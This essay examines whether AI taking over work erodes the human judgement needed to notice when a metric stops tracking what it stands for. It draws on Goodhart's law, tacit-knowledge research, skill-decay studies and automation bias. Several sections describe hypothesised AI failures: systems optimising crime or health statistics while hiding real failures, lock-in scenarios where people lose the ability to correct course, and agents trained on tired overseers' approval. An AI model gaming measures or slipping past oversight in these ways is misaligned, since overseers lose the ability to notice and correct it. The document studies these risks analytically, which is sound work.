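# Loss of human expertise and the ability to notice when a metric fails

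## Proxies, and the argument that lost expertise hides their failure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a good that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Large institutions need proxies, since nobody can run a health service on a general feeling that patients are doing well. But proxies also fail, and someone has to notice when they do. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people notice a bad measure through judgement they built up by doing the work. As AI takes over the work, the argument goes, that judgement fades, and institutions may then drift towards empty targets without anyone noticing.

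Proxy failure occurs when a proxy keeps improving, or holds steady, while the good it stands for does not. The term comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, who stress that the failure is often partial, with the proxy tracking the good less closely but still to some extent. A measure tends to stop tracking its object once people or systems optimise for it, even if nobody cheats. This underlying tendency has an older name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. John and colleagues argue that the pressure arises wherever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, and that the proxy and the good diverge unless something counteracts it.

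The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* explains why with a small model taken from earlier work on AI. In the model, the world has *n* features, and true value depends on all of them, but the proxy counts only some. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one feature means reducing another. Anyone who maximises the proxy will eventually push every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting those features can be moved to ones the proxy counts.

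Suppose there are two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, that true value is *x* + *y*, and that the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32. A planner who starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and maximises happiness alone ends near (4.25, 0), with a total of 4.25. If the planner starts at (2, 2) instead, with a total of 4, the result is a slight gain. Maximising a proxy therefore sometimes helps, but measured happiness rises in both cases, so the planner cannot tell from it whether true value has risen or fallen.

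### The ordinary repair loop

In the early 2000s the British government set a target that every patient should be able to see a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor in the National Health Service, within 48 hours. By 2004 practices were meeting the target (Fitzpatrick 2005, *The Blair backlash*), partly by holding back slots. Some refused to book anyone more than two days ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a mother named Diana Church told the prime minister, Tony Blair, on live television that her son's doctor had asked to see the boy again in a week, but the surgery would not book the visit. It told her to ring again no more than 48 hours before the time she wanted. Blair said he was astonished and conceded that targets had been "too crude" (The Irish Times, *Blair admits NHS targets have been 'too crude'*).

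The next morning, the health secretary suggested a new measure on the radio, according to HSJ (2005), a trade journal for health managers. The Independent reported that when a survey found that almost a third of patients could not book more than three days ahead, the health department announced that it would order GPs to offer advance appointments too.

This case followed the ordinary repair loop, in which someone notices that a measure no longer serves its purpose and tells people with influence, and those in charge change it. A patient with no special training prompted the repair, which counts against the view that noticing takes expertise. But the chairman of the British Medical Association's GP committee told The Irish Times that doctors, too, had always felt the target distorted priorities. Fitzpatrick thought it did the most harm to seriously and chronically ill patients, for whom continuity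 with a familiar doctor matters more than speed. He wrote as a critic of the government and from the profession's side, so his ranking of the harms is hardly neutral. Still, the fault that any caller could see was repaired within months, while a further booking rule did nothing for continuity.

Changing a measure does not guarantee that it will improve. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid a bounty for dead rats, then switched to paying for tails because the heaps of corpses had become a nuisance. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began breeding rats.

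Neth considers a general strategy in which people maximise the best proxy available, stop when things get worse, then build a better proxy and start again. This avoids the worst results only if someone can tell whether true value is rising or falling, but people use proxies because they cannot measure true value. The harm from a proxy may also appear late, or things may get worse for some other reason. Neth calls knowing when proxies are failing a difficult problem, for humans as much as for machines.

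### Christiano's "for a while"

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that the loop works only for a limited time. Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and his essay describes how the world might go if that effort fails. In the discussion below the essay, he says he expects people to do well enough to avoid catastrophe. Trial and error works for some goals, such as winning a vote or cutting reported crime, because the results can be measured quickly. Helping a voter work out what is true, or actually preventing crime, requires understanding what one is doing and why it should help. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between people's ability to achieve goals that are easy to measure and their ability to achieve those that are not. For instance, police systems optimized for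 low complaint numbers end up suppressing complaints and hiding failures.

Christiano expects people to recognise bad proxies and respond as usual, by improving them and adding ad hoc restrictions. He expects this to work "for a while", until the system becomes too complex for people to repair directly by reasoning. They then repair it by trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. There may be no single moment when a consensus forms that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer and respectable people argue that all is well.

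The argument from lost expertise gives a different reason for the limit implied by "for a while". In Christiano's account, human reasoning falls behind machine reasoning, even if it gets no worse. Lost expertise would mean that human judgement itself got worse because people had stopped exercising it. This could happen with quite modest AI, in a clinic or an audit office, long before any system outgrew human understanding. It should also be easier to prevent, since an institution can schedule practice.

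Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) proposes five mechanisms that might lock in such a world and keep people from reversing course later. Two of them, competition between companies or states and lobbying by those who profit, don't involve any loss of understanding, because everyone could see the problem and still fail to act. The other three are more closely related to that loss.

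One obstacle is genuine ambiguity. People who think all is well can point to the numbers that the AI systems are improving, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Another is dependency and deskilling. Clarke reasons that if most doctors and lawyers were AIs, society would probably close most medical and law schools to save money, and nobody could then step in for the machines. The last is opposition to taking back control, which in its mildest form doesn't require any machine to resist. Health statistics and reported life satisfaction look excellent because the systems optimise them, so people become less and less likely to realise that anything is wrong.

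Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that dependency and opposition were his own main reasons for expecting lock-in. The evidence, though, is historical analogy. For example, early farmers could hardly return to foraging because their population had grown too large for it and they had probably lost some of the skills. Clarke calls such reasoning far from decisive. Clarke also expects people to lose the ability to do the machines' jobs, which is different from losing the ability to tell that the machines have bad targets. Clarke attributes that second loss more to misleadingly good statistics than to lack of practice.

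### Two sceptics

Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, thinks the scenario is badly under-argued, because its exceptional claims rest on half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. Two of his several objections concern noticing. He argues that an automated economy should be easier to understand than the present one, because planners could track many more quantities and analyse them with better tools. The scenario would only work if people had so little insight that they missed a disaster in progress. He also argues that any system able to deceive a whole society would need roughly human-level general reasoning, and that people could train such a system on vague goals, much as they instruct one another, instead of on crude numbers.

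Christiano granted in reply that the essay had glossed over a key step, which is how systems that learn on short tasks will behave on long ones. He regards that as an open empirical question. The extra measurements help only if some of them register the neglected good, and Neth observes that even a large set of proxies can miss what matters if nobody can measure it. Ngo's point therefore applies better to sudden, large harms, which tend to show up somewhere in the data, than to a slow loss of something like continuity of care.

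The LessWrong author grue_slinky argues from history that people try a new method everywhere, quickly see where it fails to solve their problem, and stop using it there. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve large optimisation problems, and later tried it on his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. grue_slinky also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, and asked why the line between easy and hard to measure should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for huge data sets.

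The diet story is good evidence that the repair loop works when the failure is obvious to anyone who eats. But Dantzig could ignore the advice, as one commenter pointed out, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act with some autonomy. Dantzig also kept using his own sense of what a meal should be every day, so the story cannot show what happens when people lose the practice their judgement depends on.

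### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument from lost expertise has five premises.

1. Noticing that a proxy has failed relies on expert judgement, much of it tacit, which is to say that it shows in skilled performance and its holders cannot fully put it into words.
2. That judgement needs practice, both to form and to last.
3. AI removes the practice by doing the work.
4. Nothing else notices as well, whether outcome data, outsiders or other AI systems.
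5. People cannot rebuild the expertise in time once they find they need it.

The first four premises together imply that proxy failure goes undetected, and the fifth implies that it is hard to reverse. The full conclusion requires all five. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. They are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how an argument can be doubtful even when each premise sounds plausible.

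If noticing that a metric has failed does not rely on tacit expertise (1), because a patient on the telephone can spot the failure or a written rule can detect it, then losing the experts may do great harm without removing the ability to notice. The GP case suggests that noticing some faults in a measure relies on tacit expertise and noticing others does not. If people keep the judgement without practice (2), or can get it from books, AI can take over the work without weakening their ability to notice these failures.

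The claim that AI removes the practice (3) depends partly on what institutions choose. It is false wherever they keep some of the work for people, and it would also be false if directing and reviewing AI exercised the same judgement. If outcome data or an AI checker could reveal a metric's failure as well as a veteran can (4), losing the veteran would not matter for this purpose. The substitute must not share the metric's fault, however, and a checker trained on the same proxy would probably miss it.

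If people can regain expertise in time (5), the result is a period of undetected drift followed by recovery, which is harmful but not catastrophic. But people rebuild a skill only when they know they lack it, and if nothing else reveals that the measure has failed, they have no reason to start. The claim that people cannot rebuild expertise in time therefore depends largely on the claim that there is no substitute for it in detecting the failure.

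### Three skills that are easy to confuse

"Expertise" in these premises covers three abilities. Task skill is the ability to do the work without the machine. Checking skill is the ability to tell whether an output or reading is wrong. Judgement of the measure is the ability to tell whether a proxy still stands for the good, even when every reading is accurate.

A GP uses task skill to diagnose a child's cough and checking skill to spot that a computer has suggested the wrong dose. It took judgement of the measure to see that the 48-hour figure no longer reflected good care. That figure could mislead without anyone falsifying records, so an audit of the appointment records could have found every entry correct. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal as a cause of failure separate from poor data. Closer inspection might expose a bad reading, such as a false entry in a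 food diary, but it will not settle what a measure is for.

A person can be good at doing a task, spotting errors in it, or judging how it is measured without being good at all three. A proofreader can catch errors in a novel that she could not have written. A statistician who has never operated may ask whether a hospital's survival figures reward it for turning away the sickest patients, a question that a skilled surgeon there may never have considered. People also learn these skills from different feedback. A botched task is often obvious at once, and a missed error becomes clear when someone finds it, but a bad measure can keep producing favorable figures for years.

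Evidence about one skill is therefore not evidence about another. A study that finds people worse at the work than before when the machine is switched off measures task skill. An experiment that plants mistakes in a machine's advice and counts how many of them people catch measures checking skill. Either result bears on people's judgement of the measure only if the same practice sustains both skills, which needs its own evidence. AI might even improve that judgement, if people freed from routine work spend the time asking what the routine was for.

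The blurring is plain in mainstream writing on human oversight. Human oversight means having people monitor AI systems and step in when necessary, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. The worry about lost expertise goes back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983, and by 2026 it was a standard part of the oversight literature. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by twenty researchers from fields that include computer science, psychology and law, names as a central dilemma that "using AI systems may undermine the expertise needed to oversee them". It calls for deliberate investment in training.

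The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, goes further and argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because overseers need practice to stay competent and the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the feel for strategic omissions. Its test of good oversight is whether the human could still do the job without the AI. That tests skill at the task, but catching the errors the article warns about takes skill at checking. The article asserts that the two skills are linked but offers no evidence.

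Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over from a failed system, which requires task skill, from detecting its errors, and both from a slower "systemic" oversight that examines aggregate results over days or weeks. Judging the measure itself would belong in systemic oversight, if anywhere. But they define monitoring as observation against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Although their overseers must make judgements about justice and fairness, the duties they list do not include asking whether the thresholds themselves still represent what they were meant to.

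## How experts notice that a measure has gone wrong

The first premise is that noticing when a measure has failed takes expert judgement, much of it tacit. The tacit part matters to the argument because if veterans could write down how they tell a good measure from a bad one, an institution could dismiss them and rely on the document.

### What people know and cannot say

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His examples include recognising a face and riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out a rule that cyclists follow to keep their balance. For a given angle of tilt, they steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

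In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but don't, because nobody has asked or because the expert doesn't realise that a newcomer lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people. Riding a bicycle through city traffic depends on it, since the unwritten rules differ from place to place. Lynne Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins as saying that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem "more mysterious than it is".

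Judging a measure probably draws on more than one of these kinds of knowledge. A family doctor may know that a diabetic patient should keep seeing the same person. The doctor could write that down in a sentence, so this knowledge is relational. Knowing how receptionists in a busy surgery will react to a new target looks more like collective knowledge, because it would be much harder to put in a manual, and a manual from one surgery might not suit the next.

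Even taking a measurement can require tacit skill. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins stresses personal contact between scientists, but he also suggests that a small addition to written reports would help others repeat such results, so some of the missing knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been written down.

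The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that people who oversee AI can respond to a situation in ways that nobody could codify. In one of their examples, which is close to proxy failure, a military system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss the reasons for not attacking them. As evidence that such judgement can't be codified, they say that engineers would probably have coded it into the machines otherwise. But a network trained on examples can learn patterns that nobody has ever put into words, without engineers having to write them down. Whether a skill is tacit is therefore a separate question from whether a machine can have it, and the first premise concerns only whether the skill is tacit.

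### From cue to alarm

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was usually good enough, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. Klein set out his explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993).

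The commander first notices cues, such as the look of the smoke or the heat in a room, and matches them to a pattern remembered from earlier fires. From that pattern, the commander gets an idea of what to do and what should happen next. The commander imagines carrying out the action, then does it, adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible one. If events then differ from what the commander expected, the commander notices that something is wrong and has to reconsider what kind of fire this is.

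An expectation also determines what counts as a cue. In the same line of research, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care units, which treat sick and premature newborns. One experienced nurse, who was supervising a trainee near the end of the trainee's orientation, walked past a baby whose colour was off. Its skin was mottled and its belly slightly rounded. A heel prick from a blood test several minutes earlier was still bleeding, and the chart showed that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings in a row. The experienced nurse fetched the doctor, who immediately started antibiotics for a suspected infection.

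The trainee had also seen the temperature fall, but she took it to mean that the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator to correct the reading. Her supervisor had noticed the baby's colour and skin first, and when she then looked at the chart, she recognised the falling temperature as part of the pattern of a baby becoming seriously ill. *From beginner to expert*, an interview and observation study of critical care nurses, similarly found that nurses at four levels of practice differed in what they noticed about their patients and in what prompted them to act.

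*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes neonatal nurses who could recognise infections, sometimes before a blood test came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers asked them to go through particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of cues from their answers. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall, one of the interviewers, and another colleague confirmed the list with nurses from a different hospital and turned it into a training programme.

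However, the cues do not work as a checklist. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) looked at how nurses spot necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Any of several small changes may be an early sign, but nearly every baby in intensive care shows them at some point. Experienced nurses follow these changes over time and look for clusters. The teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn this.

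These studies support the claim that noticing draws on tacit skill, but they also show that patient interviewers can record much of that skill. An institution worried about losing its experts could start by interviewing them. However, interviews only collect the signs of dangers the experts have already met, so they would miss the signs of a new kind of failure.

### A steady reading from a heart that had stopped

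The instruments in those incidents gave useful information to anyone who knew how to read them, but in another of Klein's cases the instrument was misleading. He describes it in "The Power of Stories," a chapter of *Sources of Power* (1998), and Heath and Heath retell it at length in *Made to Stick* (2007).

A neonatal nurse had been watching one baby for several hours and disliked the way his colour wavered between pink and something duller. Then he turned a deep blue-black within seconds. The team assumed that a lung had collapsed, which is common in babies on ventilators, and got ready to put a tube into his chest. The nurse suspected a pneumopericardium, in which air fills the sac around the heart and squeezes it until it cannot beat. When she said so, her colleagues pointed to the heart monitor, which showed a normal 130 beats a minute. She pushed their hands away, shouted for quiet,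 listened with a stethoscope and heard no heartbeat. She started chest compressions and told the chief neonatologist to put a needle into the sac. An X-ray confirmed her diagnosis, the doctor drew off the air, and the baby survived.

The monitor had worked as designed. It detects the electrical signals that trigger the heartbeat, and in this baby those signals continued while the trapped air kept the heart from moving. The number on the screen was accurate, but it had failed as a proxy for circulation. Noticing this meant judging the measure itself, though only for one patient and for a few minutes. Nobody had been trying to improve the number, so this was not an example of Goodhart's law.

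Klein's model fits what the nurse did. The baby's colour matched a pattern that led her to expect a silent chest, whatever the screen showed. She had seen the condition once before, in a baby who died before anyone could diagnose it. The others at the incubator were also professionals, but they recognised a more common pattern, so expertise supported both conclusions. The stethoscope settled the matter because it responds to sound and didn't share the monitor's fault.

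The story shows that an expert can catch a misleading measure, but not how often experts do. A book of inspiring examples would be unlikely to include a nurse who delayed treating a collapsed lung because of a mistaken hunch. Barbara Mordue's 2005 case report describes another infant with the same condition as the baby in the story. The carers were slow to recognise it and transferred the infant with air still pressing on the heart. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a patient with fluid around the heart in its case *paradoxical pulse*. A cardiologist saw no need for an urgent scan because the vital signs were normal, and staff kept remarking how stable the patient was. The next day the patient's blood pressure collapsed and the heart stopped pumping.

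Much of what the nurse knew was also available in writing. Mordue advises staff to suspect a pneumopericardium in any infant who suddenly gets worse, especially if the breath sounds are normal and equal and the heart sounds are muffled. Doctors also have a standard name, pulseless electrical activity, for a heart that produces electrical signals without a pulse. The nurse's contribution was thinking of this at the right moment, despite a seemingly contrary reading on the screen and a room full of colleagues who disagreed.

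### Campbell on what numbers rest on

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who shaped how researchers evaluate social programmes, made a more general argument in a 1974 lecture called "Qualitative knowing in action research". He argued that numbers depend on ordinary judgement, though many social scientists assumed that numbers replace it in a proper science. To count cases of truancy, for example, someone has to decide what truancy is, trust that teachers understood the form, and recognise a nonsensical entry. A statistician can doubt any one of these judgements, but only by relying on many others.

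Local knowledge can therefore count against a figure. Campbell thought that if an evaluation shows a programme is working, but the people who run it or live with it disagree, the evaluators should treat the figure as suspect until they understand the disagreement. He thought the numbers could be just as wrong as the people on the spot. He observed that meters in physics laboratories often malfunction, and that someone usually finds the fault by having an idea of what the meter ought to show. This is Klein's violated expectation applied to an instrument. Recognising a fault this way takes skill because, as with the sapphire measurements, a disappointing reading might mean a poor crystal or a clumsy experimenter.

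Campbell's argument only partly supports the first premise, because the people on the spot need not be experts. Diana Church, who complained to Tony Blair about the 48-hour appointment target, only had direct contact with the service the figure was supposed to describe. Automation may not remove this contact. Even if software did all the work of a GP surgery, patients would still know whether they could get an appointment and whether they felt better, though they might not know whether their treatment was any good.

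People with local knowledge also have their own interests, as did the doctors who objected to that target. An institution that wants to learn from such complaints needs a way to distinguish well-founded suspicions from resentment.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein offer a test. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein much of his studying its successes, but to their surprise they agreed on most points. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue lets the expert retrieve something stored in memory.

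Recognition is reliable only if there are stable links between what people can observe and what happens next, and if people can learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and neonatal nurses work under these conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues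 without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked" because their feedback is misleading.

Spotting proxy failure in a single patient often meets the two conditions. A nurse sees hundreds of babies, and within hours or days she learns which of them were really ill. Spotting the failure of a whole measure is less likely to meet them. A hospital manager might see only a handful of targets fail in an entire career, each in its own way. The harm may take years to appear, and by then several other things will have changed. The fastest feedback usually comes from the proxy itself, so a manager who backs a bad target sees the figures improve and becomes more confident, like the physician with the typhoid patients.

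Kahneman and Klein also think that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals' skill at their daily work is therefore weak evidence that they can judge the figures others use to assess it.

Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians can tell that a case fits no familiar category and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. They can do this without having seen the problem before, because ordinary practice has taught them very well what normal looks like. Pilots who sense that an instrument is giving a false reading seem to draw on a similar ability.

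This suggests that noticing a failed measure takes two steps. Experts are well placed to recognize that a particular patient is doing badly although her figures are good. Deciding that the measure itself has failed requires finding out how many such patients there are and ruling out other explanations, and an expert's intuition has no special authority in that step. For example, cardiologists trusted drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats until a trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. The first premise is therefore most plausible if it claims only that experts find the troubling cases, which someone then has to count.

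Even experts have difficulty noticing slow change. Each step in a gradual decline may look unremarkable, and an expert's sense of what is normal comes partly from recent cases. If a doctor's patients get slightly less attention each year for ten years, the doctor may never see a case that violates expectations, because those expectations have fallen too. Klein's mechanism is therefore least likely to catch gradual proxy failure, which is the most worrying kind.

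### What formulas do better

A long line of research suggests that institutions should avoid relying on expert judgement where they can. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and whether patients relapsed. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information available to the professionals.

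Later work confirmed the pattern. Kahneman and Klein describe a review from 2000 of 136 such studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from the personality test profiles of 861 patients whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight that person gave to each of the test's eleven scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though they used no extra information. Much of their advantage came from consistency. A model weights the scales the same way every time, whereas a clinician who sees the same file twice may reach two different conclusions.

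Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have a clear advantage over people where cues are weak and noisy. Formulas also do better in highly predictable settings, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. Lending is a noisy setting. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint, so automated scoring has made loan decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

In each of these contests, researchers chose an outcome first and then compared how well clinicians and a formula predicted it, so the results don't show who should choose the measure. A formula may predict college grades better than an admissions officer does, but that comparison doesn't test whether grades are a good proxy for education. Kahneman and Klein list what people need before they can build such a formula, including confidence that they have the right variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of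 similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. When a proxy is failing, the second requirement is the one in dispute. Kahneman and Klein also agree that people must keep supervising a formula once it is in use, and they warn that automation bias makes this hard, because people become more passive when a machine is in charge.

Still, Meehl's finding casts doubt on the first premise. Clinicians who contradict themselves when the outcome is well defined are unlikely to become more consistent when it is vague. An institution that wants its experts to monitor its measures would benefit from making their judgement more systematic, for instance by regularly asking several of them the same questions separately.

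Klein's "premortem" could also help. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. It would be easy to adapt to a new target. A surgery's staff could imagine that they had met the 48-hour target every month for two years but their patients were worse off, and then write down how that had happened.

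### Why warnings about rare failures are easy to ignore

If experts notice failing measures, but imperfectly, whether to heed their warnings depends partly on how rare the failures are. Suppose, hypothetically, that a skilled expert examines 1,000 cases and the measure has failed in 20 of them (2 per cent). The expert flags 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound cases. That makes 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only about 25 per cent of the warnings are right.

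Now suppose the expert's judgement has faded, so that they catch 40 per cent of the failures and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound cases. The expert gives 8 correct warnings and 98 false ones. They still catch half as many failures as before, but a manager who follows up the warnings now finds a real problem about one time in thirteen.

Before any warning, the odds that a case is a failure are 1 to 49. A warning multiplies those odds by the expert's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. For the skilled expert, this ratio is 80/5, or 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 49. For the faded expert, it is 40/10, or 4, which raises them to 4 to 49. Halving the hit rate and doubling the false-alarm rate therefore cuts the ratio to a quarter.

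A second opinion helps a great deal if the two experts make their mistakes independently, because the ratios multiply.

| Who raises the warning | Failures flagged, of 20 | Sound cases flagged, of 980 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled expert | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| One faded expert | 8 | 98 | 8% |
| Two skilled experts who agree | about 13 | about 2 | 84% |
| Two faded experts who agree | about 3 | about 10 | 25% |

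Two experts whose skills have faded are as believable when they agree as one skilled expert, but together they catch only about 3 of the 20 failures, while the skilled expert catches 16. Real colleagues are also rarely independent. People who trained together and look at the same dashboard tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it is in the table.

The easier a warning is to check, the less accurate it needs to be. The nurse's colleagues could test her claim in seconds with a stethoscope, so she would have been worth listening to even if she were right only one time in thirteen. Reviewing a national target may take months and embarrass the minister who set it, and a health department that found nothing wrong in twelve reviews out of thirteen would probably stop doing them.

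## How skill is lost when machines do the work

The second and third premises, that judgement needs practice and that AI removes that practice, together describe three problems. Experienced people forget how to do work they no longer do. Newcomers never learn it, because the machine does the tasks they would have learned on. And the loss goes unnoticed, because the results are still good while the machine is running. Psychologists have studied how skills fade for more than a century, but research on newcomers and on hidden loss is much more recent.

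### How fast a skill fades

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known early meta-analysis of skill retention in 1998, pooling 178 results. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) restates those results. On average, people performed 0.95 standard deviations worse after a period without practice than at the end of training. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 16th percentile. The loss did not grow steadily with time. It was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 after more than a year, though the last figure is based on only three results.

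Tatel suspected that mixing different kinds of skill had obscured the pattern, and repeated the analysis on studies from the same period that tested only physical skills. In these studies, accuracy fell by 0.13 in the first week and by 2.51 after more than a year.

The newest meta-analysis, Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

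These rates come mostly from people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped practising it, so they probably overstate how fast a veteran declines. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill research for aviation, describes a 1968 experiment on simulated space missions in which people trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as people trained for 120. Long gaps are also rare in the data. In Tatel's dissertation, 44 per cent of the gaps between training and retest were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. But many tests let people warm up and relearn as they went, which hides some of the loss. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (Ackerman and Tatel, 2024) concludes that nobody can yet say definitively how much skill survives a period of disuse.

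It is even less clear which skills fade fastest. In Tatel's data, skill at laboratory tasks, such as tracking a moving dot, faded by about 0.16 standard deviations a month, compared with about 0.05 for real tasks such as resuscitation or marksmanship. Skill at complex tasks lasted better than skill at simple ones. Gawron's older studies point to a different contrast, between continuous steering and remembering a sequence of steps. In a 1972 simulation of flying a spacecraft into orbit, people's control of the craft held up fairly well for three months, but their command of the procedures had dropped sharply after one. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier reviews in which mentally demanding skills faded faster than physical ones. If that is right, AI threatens the skills that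 fade faster, because it takes over mental work more than physical work.

These findings cover only a narrow range of task skills. Tatel counted only skills that involve a physical action and left out tests of recognition, which would have excluded a nurse's ability to recognise a sick baby. The meta-analyses make it plausible that the ability to judge a measure fades too, but they do not show how fast.

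These studies suggest that a little practice greatly slows the loss of skill. Accuracy faded more slowly when people occasionally performed the task, even if only in an earlier test. AI would therefore have to take away nearly all the practice, not just most of it, to produce the same losses.

### Bainbridge's irony

When people work with AI, the machine usually takes over part of their job and they stay to watch it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, pointed out that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person whatever they could not automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing, and an operator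 who only watches loses both. As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the situations in which they have to act become more unusual.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than anyone can read them. Its user, who is also its overseer, gets tired of approving and stops looking closely. The user also does less of the underlying work and understands it less well, so the next plan is harder to judge.

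Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they present it as a risk and not as something they have observed. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, which makes approval a proxy for correct work that someone has properly checked. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, and careful checking will become even rarer. Approval rates could rise the whole time. The loss of judgement would then both help cause the proxy to fail and hide the failure.

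The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but a weaker reason to think that overseers lose skill, because much of the paper's evidence concerns fatigue and shortcuts. The experienced programmers it describes, who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, may know how to check the code but not be doing so.

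### Deskilling and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny while the machine is in use. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes its two forms. People miss a problem because no alert appeared, or they drop a correct judgement because the machine disagreed. Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. Automation bias disappears when the automation is removed, as Macnamara and colleagues point out, but deskilling remains.

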